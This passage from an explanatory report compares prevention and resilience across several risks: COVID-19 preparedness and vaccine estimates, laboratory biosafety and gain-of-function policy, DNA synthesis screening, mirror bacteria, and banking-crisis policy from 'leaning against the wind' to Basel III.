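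### Plans that start after spillover

Bernstein and colleagues complained that prominent plans for preventing pandemics start only after people become ill. In 2020 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO), called for more spending on vaccines, drugs and tests but did not mention preventing spillover. A panel on pandemic financing for the G20 group of large economies said it was considering only what happens after spillover. *Prevention of zoonotic spillover* makes the same complaint about the World Bank's Pandemic Fund and the WHO's draft pandemic treaty.

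One reason to spend more on the later stages is that a hospital can notice unusual pneumonia whether the virus came from a bat, a pig or a laboratory, whereas protecting a forest guards against only some of these sources. But this does not justify spending nothing on cheap measures such as farm controls. Prevention programmes are also easy to stop. *Interventions to Reduce Risk for Pathogen Spillover and Early Disease Spread* warns that they are subject to changes in government priorities. It describes the US Agency for International Development as a continuing supporter, but the Trump administration closed that agency in 2025.

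### Did preparedness help against COVID-19?

The Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, about two months before doctors identified the first cases of COVID-19. The index, created by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and others, scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment", which includes political stability, infrastructure and public trust. The United States came first with 83.5, but by the middle of 2022 COVID-19 had killed more than a million Americans.

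The scores came from public information, which can show that a country has laboratories and an emergency plan but not how well its leaders will use them. In February 2020 the first American test kits were faulty, and federal rules delayed laboratories that wanted to use their own tests. The virus therefore spread for weeks with hardly any testing, when contact tracing would have been easiest. The national stockpile was short of masks because the government had not replaced those it handed out during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Federal and state leaders then disagreed openly about masks and closures.

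The Index had ranked the United States 175th for access to healthcare and given it the lowest possible score for public confidence in government. Good laboratories can offset low trust when scores are averaged, but they may not in a pandemic, because a positive test stops few infections if the patient cannot afford to stay at home or ignores the advice to do so.

In early comparisons across countries, preparedness looked useless or even harmful. According to *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, countries with higher Index scores had somewhat more reported deaths per person by July 2020, with a correlation of 0.31 (0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one). Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation of 0.52 among major EU countries and Britain early in the pandemic. It had disappeared by the end of 2020,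 and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that higher-scoring countries tended to have fewer deaths.

Part of the early result came from how countries count deaths. A country with good laboratories finds more of its COVID-19 deaths, and it also tends to have more old people, who are much more likely to die of the disease. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, reported death rates rose slightly with the Index score, but correcting for missing deaths removed the link, and also correcting for age reversed it. After both corrections, a 10 per cent higher score went with a death rate about 16 per cent lower 100 days after a country's first case and about 10 per cent lower at 300 days, which fits the idea that preparation matters most early on.

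Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, made a similar correction for 183 countries. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number expected if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. The world average of this ratio was 1.79. After they adjusted for income per person, each additional 5 points on the Index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower.

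Several members of the Index's own team co-wrote the paper, and its result depends on which death estimates are used. It did not hold with estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths, and many poor countries undercount those. But the estimates that did show a link came from a statistical model that filled large gaps in the same countries' records.

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this difficulty by using only 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link mostly disappeared within the separate groups of advanced and emerging economies. The paper concluded that the Index mainly measures how developed a country is. But splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a modest effect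 harder to detect, so preparedness may still have helped.

The individual parts of the Index show the same pattern. In Ledesma and colleagues' data, mortality correlated at −0.60 with government effectiveness, but only at −0.12 with practising response plans and −0.03 with emergency operations. These figures do not adjust for income, but they fit Wildavsky's view that people cope with the unexpected mainly by drawing on general resources. Competent government may be the most important of these resources, and trust may be another. Bollyky and colleagues found in 2022 that countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections, while Index scores made no clear difference.

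### How many lives did vaccines save?

Covid-19 vaccines clearly saved many lives, but the main estimates of how many differ about eightfold. Watson and colleagues fitted a model of transmission to deaths in 185 countries, then ran it again without vaccines. They estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021 based on officially reported deaths, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths.

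*COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*, published by Scimex, reports a 2025 estimate by John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues that COVID-19 vaccines had prevented only 2.5 million deaths up to 2024, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4 million. They made the estimate by age group, using assumptions about how many people would have caught the virus, how many of those would have died, and how well vaccines protected them, rather than simulating an epidemic. Most of the benefit went to older people.

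One difference is that vaccines can also protect unvaccinated people by slowing the spread. But that explains little of the gap, because direct protection accounts for 15.5 million of the 19.8 million deaths that Watson and colleagues estimated vaccines prevented. Most of the gap must come from the two groups' different estimates of how many people would have died without vaccines.

In the version of Watson's model based on excess deaths, 31.4 million people would have died in that year without vaccines, compared with 11.6 million who did. The model assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same way even with nearly three times as many deaths. But many people would have stayed at home more, and governments would have kept restrictions for longer. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for this. Their estimate of lives saved is therefore probably too high,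 but it leaves out the benefit of lifting restrictions, which vaccines allowed countries to do. The total from Ioannidis and colleagues also depends on their assumptions, and would be higher if they had assumed a higher death rate from infection.

The study that CIDRAP describes estimates that vaccines saved 2.4 million lives in 141 countries during their first eight months of use, and that equal access would have raised the total to about 3 million. Watson and colleagues found that if every low-income country had vaccinated 40 per cent of its population by the end of 2021, vaccines would have prevented more than twice as many deaths there.

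On Watson's figures, about 6.4 million people had died before anyone outside a trial was vaccinated, and 11.6 million died in the year after that. Inventing a vaccine faster would have helped, but once one existed, the larger problem was making enough doses and getting people to take them. An early response and vaccines can work together, as they did in New Zealand, which closed its borders in March 2020 and kept infections very low until most adults had had two doses. Its overall death rate in 2020 and 2021 was no higher than normal.

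### The 100 Days Mission and the Pandemic Agreement

In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine was authorised 326 days after the virus's genome was published. Barnsley and colleagues estimated in 2024 that meeting the target would have prevented a further 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021, or 11 million if manufacturing and health systems had also been better. Their model shares many of the assumptions behind Watson's high figures.

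Recent outbreaks suggest that such speed depends on earlier work. Rwanda began giving an experimental vaccine nine days after it declared an outbreak of Marburg virus in 2024, and Uganda started a vaccine trial against Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, within four days in 2025. Scientists had developed both vaccines beforehand. For an unknown virus, the nearest equivalent is to prepare vaccines for each major family of viruses and adapt one when needed.

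The United States, which paid for much of the rapid work on COVID-19 vaccines, has since cut this kind of preparation. In 2025 the government cancelled Moderna's contract for a bird flu vaccine and wound down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Developers can redesign mRNA vaccines quickly because they need only the virus's genetic sequence. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections, and the government put $500 million into vaccines made from whole inactivated viruses instead. Whole-virus vaccines are an established technology, but manufacturers have to grow the virus first. CEPI, an international fund that leads the vaccine part of the 100 Days Mission, later agreed to pay for a large trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine.

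WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It requires governments to plan for preventing spillover as well as for surveillance and response, though each country decides how. This partly addresses the complaint about earlier plans. The agreement is also meant to avoid a repeat of the unequal distribution of 2021. Participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO, donating at least half of that, in return for access to samples and genetic data.

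The members left the details of this exchange to an annex, which they aimed to finish by May 2026. Countries can sign the Agreement only after the WHO's members adopt the annex, and the Agreement takes effect only after 60 countries have ratified it. The WHO's tobacco treaty needed 40 ratifications and came into force after 21 months, so on a similar timetable the Pandemic Agreement would not apply before 2028. It would not bind the United States, which left the WHO in January 2026.

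## What protects against pathogens made or stored in laboratories?

An outbreak can start with a laboratory accident or a deliberate release. An accident usually begins with one infected worker, whose colleagues know which microbes the worker was handling. An attacker can choose the pathogen, the time and the place, and can hide what happened. If the hazard event is again an outbreak, laboratory safety and control of dangerous materials count as prevention, while detection, respirators and vaccines count as resilience.

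### Smallpox in Birmingham, SARS in Beijing

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox in August 1978, ten months after the world's last natural case, and died in September. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. An official inquiry thought the virus had probably reached her through a service duct. Experts disputed this in court, the university was acquitted of safety offences, and nobody has established how she caught it.

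Health officials vaccinated her contacts and quarantined about 500 people. Her mother was the only other person to fall ill, and she recovered. Other laboratories then destroyed their smallpox stocks or handed them over, which prevented any later leak from those sites. Eventually only one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia officially held the virus.

SARS escaped from laboratories more often. After the epidemic ended in July 2003, a student in Singapore caught the virus from a contaminated sample while working on a different virus. A scientist in Taiwan caught it while cleaning up a spill in a high-containment laboratory. Neither infected anyone else. In Beijing in 2004, researchers handled virus that they wrongly believed they had inactivated, and the resulting outbreak infected nine people and killed one of them, the mother of an infected student. Officials stopped it by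 isolating patients and monitoring hundreds of contacts.

In Birmingham and Beijing, prevention failed but the response worked, partly because smallpox and SARS are easier to contain than influenza. The smallpox vaccine works even when given shortly after exposure, and people with SARS spread it mainly once they are visibly ill. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was nearly identical to strains from about 1950, which is hard to explain unless it had been kept in a freezer. Many virologists suspect that a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial released it.

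Nobody knows how often laboratory accidents happen, partly because reporting rules have gaps. The American guidelines apply to institutions funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and cover only work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them to all biohazards, including unmodified microbes. According to NIH's summary (2026), the draft would require institutions to report every incident in the two highest-security types of laboratory and any suspected infection of a worker.

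### Biosafety levels and the weapons ban

Four preventive measures do most of the work, and they protect against different things:

| Measure | Against accidents | Against deliberate release |
|---|---|---|
| Biosafety levels | The main protection | Little help against authorised staff |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | Bans weapons programmes, without inspections |
| Limits on risky research | Fewer dangerous pathogens to escape | Fewer to steal or copy |
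| DNA synthesis screening | Little | Makes some pathogens harder to obtain |

Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4. Level 2 laboratories handle microbes such as salmonella. Level 3 is for serious airborne diseases such as tuberculosis, so air flows inwards and leaves through filters. Level 4 is for viruses such as Ebola, and workers there typically wear sealed suits with their own air supply.

These precautions depend on staff knowing what they are handling. Staff in Beijing did not, and the US Defense Department made a similar mistake with anthrax. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, the department shipped live bacteria to laboratories in several states and abroad for years because its staff thought they had killed the bacteria with radiation.

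Biosafety levels also do little to stop someone allowed into the laboratory. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at the Army's biodefence institute. He died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It has more than 180 members but no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped launch the treaty and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the military's role until 1992.

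Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheating while exposing commercial and defence secrets. The objection has some merit, because a fermenter can make either a vaccine or a weapon and a small sample can grow into a large stock, whereas a nuclear bomb programme needs large and distinctive enrichment plants. Inspections might still have made a biological weapons programme the size of the Soviet one harder to hide.

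### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, altered bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. This is the best-known example of gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new or stronger abilities. The US government paused funding for some such research in 2014 and allowed it again in 2017, subject to review.

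A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadline had passed without a new policy.

The United States Government's (2026) new policy, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Research counts as dangerous if it could do serious harm to society and it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it to evade vaccines or treatments, and recreating an extinct one. Borderline projects go to a single national review board.

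Researchers first judge their own projects, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which they answer no. After a violation, an institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years. Purely computational work is mostly exempt, and so are laboratories that take no federal money, although the policy encourages them to adopt similar checks.

The government set deadlines of October for creating the board and November for issuing detailed guidance. Projects already flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until both are in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

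The best argument for allowing such research is that defenders need to know what a pathogen could become. Developers of antiviral drugs, for example, grow viruses with a drug to see how easily resistance appears, so that doctors don't rely on a treatment that will soon fail. But that experiment can produce a resistant virus, which is one of the seven outcomes. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology says that closing down such broad categories of work would weaken the response to future outbreaks, and that the government should instead fund safer facilities and training. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products and asks reviewers to weigh benefits against harms, so its effect depends largely on how they apply it.

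The best argument against this research is that one accident could outweigh everything it achieves. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a laboratory working for a year on a highly transmissible and deadly influenza virus would have a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic, which came to between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths. They multiplied the rate at which staff in American high-containment laboratories had caught infections by the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic.

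Fouchier replied that an infection should spread beyond his own laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. He reached this figure by lowering the risk for each precaution in turn, which is right only if the precautions fail independently. After Fukushima, it is hard to trust such an estimate. The higher estimate is also weak, because it applies an average from many laboratories to a few that take unusual care.

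Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worries more about what scientists publish. Esvelt (2021) told Congress that anyone who wants to cause a pandemic has to know of a virus that would do it and obtain a working sample. He thought nobody then had credible access to such a weapon, but that thousands of people soon would if scientists identified suitable viruses, because many could already make a virus from its published sequence. His argument counts against searching for unknown animal viruses, which Dobson and colleagues recommended for natural outbreaks. The search lowers the risk of spillover but may raise the risk of an attack.

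The two sides agree on more than they appear to in public. Much useful research needs no enhanced pathogen. For example, the design of several COVID-19 vaccines built on earlier work that stabilised a protein from a related coronavirus. Experiments such as resistance testing are harder to judge because the useful result is also the hazard.

### DNA synthesis screening

Many large DNA suppliers have for years voluntarily screened orders for dangerous sequences and checked who their customers are, but suppliers that skip these checks save money. In a test that the FBI approved in 2023, Esvelt's group ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them.

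The United States now requires screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders, but only for part of the market. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. New benchtop machines, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, must not run any job that the screening software has not approved. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

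Privately funded buyers can use suppliers that don't screen, and a later president can revise the policy. 王 (2026) reports further objections in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Esvelt pointed out that the policy leaves out shorter sequences and that a buyer can divide an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can modify pathogens without ordering DNA. NIST also has no guaranteed money for its new duties.

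The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would have the Commerce Department write binding rules, and the House has a similar bill. Both bills lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Even if one became law, foreign suppliers would still be free to sell outside the United States. About 34 per cent of the world's suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful, because foreign firms that want American customers may adopt American rules for all their orders.

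### Delay, Detect, Defend

Gronvall considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a pandemic from any source. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt (2022) combines prevention and resilience in one plan. He expects that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people will be able to cause a pandemic on their own, so he does not think prevention can work indefinitely and wants to use it to gain time for building defences.

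To delay attacks, he proposes screening all DNA orders and making laboratories liable for the catastrophes they cause. He also proposes a ban, modelled on the nuclear test ban, on experiments that test whether a virus could start a pandemic. Detection would rely on sequencing that can pick up any spreading pathogen. The defences include respirators for essential workers and germicidal lights in buildings. They are meant to keep food, water, power, policing and healthcare going while society eliminates the virus.

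Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 2 per cent, controls halve it, and good defences take ten years to build. The chance of an attack before the defences are ready is about 18 per cent without controls and about 10 per cent with them. If nobody builds the defences, however, the controls only postpone the danger, and the cumulative chance of an attack reaches about 18 per cent after twenty years instead of ten.

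Vaccines play a smaller part in this plan than in the 100 Days Mission. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Esvelt said the omicron variant infected half of Europe in the 100 days after scientists first sequenced it. An attacker who released a virus at several airports at once would give it a head start over any natural outbreak, so even a very fast vaccine would come too late for many people.

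The forecast of tens of thousands of capable people is the weakest part of the case. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s, yet its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin killed nobody. Practical skill has so far been a barrier, though AI assistance might lower it. Much of the plan makes sense even if the forecast is wrong, because the defences would also work against natural pandemics and accidents.

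### Defences that work against unknown pathogens

Most tests for disease look for a particular virus. Metagenomic sequencing reads whatever genetic material is in a sample, so it can in principle reveal a pathogen nobody has seen before. One way to find such a pathogen is to look for any sequence that becomes more common at a steady exponential rate. This could expose a virus that spreads unnoticed for years, as HIV did.

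Sewage is a convenient sample because it covers a whole city without anyone having to see a doctor. In 2024 Tisza and colleagues found H5N1 bird flu by sequencing wastewater in all ten Texas cities they monitored. Their method first picked out genetic material resembling thousands of known viruses, so it could detect a wide range of viruses but would miss an entirely new one. Without that step, finding a respiratory virus early requires a great deal of sequencing, because the virus may account for less than one in a million of the fragments in sewage. SecureBio, which Esvelt co-founded, works on this problem through what used to be called the Nucleic Acid Observatory. An early warning can save lives only if officials act on an unfamiliar sequence before many people are ill.

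Respirators filter out particles regardless of which microbe they carry. A well-fitting N95 respirator stops at least 95 per cent of the test particles that are hardest to filter. Results in hospitals are less clear. Loeb and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned about 1,000 health workers to N95s or medical masks, and COVID-19 infected about 9 per cent of the N95 group and 10 per cent of the mask group. The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit or a modest harm, and staff could also catch the virus at home. At a hospital in Cambridge, England, Ferris and colleagues (2021) found that staff on COVID-19 wards had far more infections than other staff until the hospital gave them better respirators, after which most of the difference disappeared. Other changes may have contributed, since the study was a before-and-after comparison.

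Ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of microbes in the air. During a measles epidemic in 1941, 13 per cent of the susceptible children in Philadelphia-area classrooms with ultraviolet lamps caught the disease, compared with 54 per cent in classrooms without them. Later school trials were disappointing, probably because the children also mixed on buses and at home. In Lima, Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs that had no other exposure. Lamps near the ward's ceiling cut the share of animals infected from 35 to about 10 per cent.

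Older germicidal ultraviolet lamps can burn skin and eyes, so they have to shine above people's heads. Far-UVC light has a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates skin, so it can shine directly into occupied rooms. Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that it removed 98 per cent of airborne bacteria from a room-sized chamber within five minutes. It also produces some ozone, so the room needs ventilation. Evidence that ultraviolet light prevents ordinary respiratory infections is still limited. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) put germicidal lamps in the shared areas of Australian nursing homes and found no statistically significant reduction in these infections in their main comparison.

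In *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues call for both reliable respirators and buildings that clean their own air. Respirators protect people where there are no air-cleaning lamps, and the lamps still protect people who take their masks off to eat. Both work well in tests where they cover all of the exposure, but the trials in schools and nursing homes show how much of this benefit people lose when they spend the rest of the day unprotected.

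### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can take two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and the scientists who studied the danger thought it would take at least a decade.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create mirror cells, warned in *Science* against creating them (Adamala and colleagues, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and some immune defences can respond only after enzymes cut up a microbe's proteins. Mirror molecules might evade both the recognition and the enzymes, so an infection could grow almost unchecked in people, animals and plants. The viruses and predators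 that limit ordinary bacteria probably could not attack mirror bacteria either.

The scientists thought some drugs might work against mirror bacteria, and chemists could make mirror versions of existing antibiotics. But doctors could not treat every infected person indefinitely, and nobody could treat forests, crops and wild animals. Once the bacteria had established themselves in soil or water, removing them might be impossible. The scientists therefore recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, or fund work towards creating them, unless compelling evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. They did not want to stop research on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and could be used in long-lasting drugs.

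Critics replied that the danger was remote and speculative. The biochemist Andrew Ellington compared a ban to outlawing the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. Others doubted that a mirror bacterium could find enough to eat, since most nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for it. The 38 scientists had considered this and answered that some nutrients have no handedness and ordinary bacteria can grow on them. Nobody can test whether a mirror bacterium would spread in the wild without making one, which the scientists want to avoid.

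Mirror bacteria would also defeat some defences meant to work against any pathogen. Standard sequencing relies on natural enzymes, which cannot read mirror DNA. Respirators should still work because they filter by particle size, and ultraviolet light should damage mirror DNA as much as ordinary DNA. These measures would protect people indoors, but not their food supply.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' rule therefore implies that nearly all the effort should go into preventing a release. Prevention is also unusually cheap now, because no laboratory has a mirror bacterium to guard and no industry depends on one.

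In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. The American policy of July 2026 goes further where it applies, by barring federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms, which a footnote classes as dangerous gain-of-function research. *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, by Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long criticised risky experiments, calls the footnote "excellent". The policy does not bind private laboratories that take no federal money, or scientists funded by other governments.

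## What did finance learn from its crises?

Banks fail fairly often, and their customers usually move to another bank. In a banking crisis, many banks fail or need rescuing at about the same time, and the survivors cut their lending. Here the hazard event is such a crisis, and the damage is mainly the jobs and output lost afterwards. Crises are common enough to study statistically, which is hardly possible with meltdowns or severe pandemics. *‘Leaning against the wind’ and the risk of financial crises* (Schularick, ter Steege and Ward, 2021) puts the average risk at 3.4 per cent a year, or roughly one crisis per country every 30 years, based on about 150 years of data from advanced economies.

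### How a bank fails

A bank pays for its loans and investments partly with borrowed money, mostly deposits, and partly with equity, which regulators call capital. Capital is the owners' stake in the bank, not cash set aside. Leverage is the bank's assets divided by its equity. The table shows two banks with the same assets that each lose 6 on bad loans.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 100 |
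| Deposits and other debt | 95 | 90 |
| Equity | 5 | 10 |
| Leverage | 20 | 10 |
| Equity after a loss of 6 | −1 | 4 |

Bank A now owes more than it owns, so it is insolvent. Bank B survives, but its leverage has risen to 23.5. To get back to 10, it would have to raise 5.4 in new equity or shrink its assets from 94 to 40. If many banks shrink at once, businesses cannot borrow and asset prices fall, which causes further losses. Capital just large enough to prevent a failure can therefore still leave the economy severely short of credit.

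A run can destroy a bank that has made no bad loans. Suppose Banks A and B each hold 10 in cash and 90 in loans, and can sell loans in a hurry for only 80 per cent of their value. Bank A has equity of 5 and Bank B has equity of 10. After paying out its cash, Bank A can raise another 20 by selling loans worth 25, but the loss of 5 wipes out its equity, so it cannot survive withdrawals of more than 30. Bank B can survive withdrawals of up to 50 because it has more equity. Depositors who suspect trouble have good reason to withdraw their money first, because those who wait may not get all of it back.

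A central bank can stop this by lending to a solvent bank against its loans, so that the bank doesn't have to sell them. Deposit insurance removes most of the reason to run, but it also makes depositors less careful about where they put their money.

### Lean or clean

Before 2008, economists disagreed about how a central bank should respond when credit and asset prices rise very fast. One option was prevention, in which the bank would "lean" against the boom by keeping interest rates higher than inflation and employment alone would justify. The other was to rely on resilience and "clean" up afterwards with low interest rates and emergency loans.

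Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) until 2006, favoured cleaning up after bubbles rather than trying to stop them. He argued that nobody could be sure a boom was a bubble until it burst, and that a rate rise big enough to stop one would probably cause the recession it was meant to avoid. Ben Bernanke, his eventual successor, added in 2002 that interest rates were the wrong tool because they affect all borrowers, not just speculators. He preferred to leave financial stability to regulation and emergency lending. He also said the Fed's attempt to stop stock-market speculation in 1928 and 1929 had helped cause the Great Depression. When technology shares collapsed in 2000, the Fed cut rates quickly and the recession was mild, which seemed to prove them right.

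Claudio Borio and William White, of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, disagreed, arguing that dangerous booms can build up while inflation is low, so a central bank that watches only inflation will miss them. They thought unusually fast growth in both credit and asset prices was warning enough, even if the bank couldn't identify a bubble exactly. They also thought that cutting rates in every bust without raising them in the boom would leave more debt and less room to cut each time.

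The 2008 crisis showed that cleaning up after a bubble burst could be far more expensive than Greenspan had expected. American unemployment reached 10 per cent even though the Fed cut its rate almost to zero. But this did not prove that leaning against the bubble beforehand would have cost less.

*Cost-Benefit Analysis of Leaning Against the Wind* (Svensson, 2017) tries to weigh the costs and benefits of raising interest rates to make financial crises less likely. In its estimates, if a central bank keeps its rate 1 percentage point higher for a year, unemployment rises by about 0.5 percentage points within two years and household debt falls by about 1 per cent after inflation. Because crises tend to follow fast growth in debt, the probability of being in a crisis also falls some four years later, by at most 0.2 percentage points from about 6 per cent.

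Svensson assumed that a crisis adds 5 points to unemployment, and he measured harm by the square of the deviation from the best achievable rate, so that large increases count for much more than small ones. A simplified version, which ignores the timing, looks like this:

| | Without leaning | With leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if there is no crisis | 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 |
| Harm in a crisis | 5² = 25 | 5.5² = 30.25 |
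| Probability of a crisis | 6% | 5.8% |
| Expected harm | 1.5 | 1.99 |

Leaning would have to lower the probability of a crisis to about 4.2 per cent to break even in this version. More than half of the cost of leaning comes from the possibility that a crisis strikes when unemployment is already higher, which earlier studies had left out. In Svensson's full calculation, the effect of interest rates on the probability of a crisis would have to be 6.4 times his estimate for leaning to break even. That figure assumes debt stays lower permanently. If debt eventually returns to its old path, it has to grow faster later, and leaning mostly postpones the risk.

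Svensson noted in *CB Analysis of Leaning Against the Wind* (2016) that most of the officials who set American interest rates had reached a similar view by April 2016. The BIS objected that he had looked at a single rate rise instead of a steady policy, and had used debt growth instead of a broader measure of the financial cycle. Svensson replied that he had also examined a continuing policy, and that anyone with a better predictor of crises could put it into his model.

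His result depends partly on assuming that a crisis adds the same 5 points however weak the economy already is. If a crisis instead leaves the economy equally weak with or without earlier leaning, leaning is worthwhile, but only by a few hundredths of a percentage point. Leaving out house prices may be a more serious gap. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Cost-benefit Analysis of Leaning against the Wind* (2019) notes that interest rates strongly affect house prices and that housing bubbles help to predict crises, whereas Svensson's estimate works through debt, which responds slowly.

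### When rates rise too late

Later studies suggest that the effect of a rate rise depends on what came before it. Schularick and colleagues studied rate rises that countries with fixed exchange rates had to copy from a larger neighbour, as Sweden did from Germany in 1991. These rises had little to do with conditions at home, so their effect is easier to isolate. A rise of 1 percentage point increased the risk of a crisis by 3.6 percentage points, and by about 10 during a boom. Leaning did not make crises milder either, since GDP fell by around 8 per cent with or without it. The results apply to surprise increases and are weak evidence about a central bank that leans predictably from early on.

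Keeping rates too low also raises the risk, but more slowly. Grimm, Jordà and colleagues (2026), in *Loose Monetary Policy and Financial Instability*, compared interest rates with an estimate of the natural rate, the level that keeps inflation stable at full employment. When rates averaged 1 percentage point lower relative to the natural rate over five years, the probability of a crisis five to seven years later was 2.2 percentage points higher. The normal probability for a three-year period is 10.5 per cent.

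*Monetary Policy, Inflation, and Crises* (Jiménez, Kuvshinov and colleagues, 2026) shows how the two findings fit together. In 17 countries since 1870, interest rate rises made a banking crisis more likely only after a long period of cuts. After such a period, a rise of 1 percentage point over three years added 12 percentage points to the three-year probability of a crisis. The probability was 36 per cent when cuts followed by rises coincided with a boom in credit and asset prices, and about 10 per cent when only one of the two was present.

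If a central bank notices a boom late, both stopping it and letting it continue are therefore dangerous. This supports Borio's advice to act early. But it is mainly evidence against keeping interest rates unusually low for long periods, and a central bank that avoids this still has to accept some of the unemployment that Svensson counted.

Bernanke's preference for regulation has held up better than Greenspan's confidence in cleaning up after a crash. Macroprudential policy means rules meant to protect the financial system as a whole, such as limits on how much people can borrow against a house. Brandão-Marques, Gelos and colleagues, in *Leaning Against the Wind*, found that when credit was easy, tightening these rules brought net benefits, while raising interest rates brought net losses.

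### The rules built after 2008

Regulators from the main financial centres agreed on the Basel III standards in 2010. These raised the minimum for common equity, the best kind of capital, from 2 to 4.5 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, and added a buffer of 2.5 per cent. Risk weighting counts safer assets at less than their full value. A bank whose assets count at half their value can therefore meet the combined 7 per cent requirement with capital equal to only 3.5 per cent of its total assets. For this reason, Basel III also has a leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3 per cent of total assets, however safe they look. The largest banks need more capital on both measures.

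During a credit boom, a countercyclical buffer lets regulators require banks to hold extra capital of up to 2.5 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. Regulators can release the buffer in the bust so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. The buffer also gives regulators a way to counter a boom without raising interest rates for everyone.

The liquidity rules deal with runs. One requires banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Another requires them to fund long-term loans mostly with money that is unlikely to be withdrawn within a year.

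In a stress test, regulators estimate what a severe recession would do to each bank's capital. The Fed's first big test, in 2009, covered 19 institutions and found that ten needed a total of $75 billion more capital. Publishing the results helped calm the crisis, because investors could see which banks were sound and how large the shortfalls were. The regular tests since then have been mainly preventive, because a bank that does badly has to hold more capital before any recession comes.

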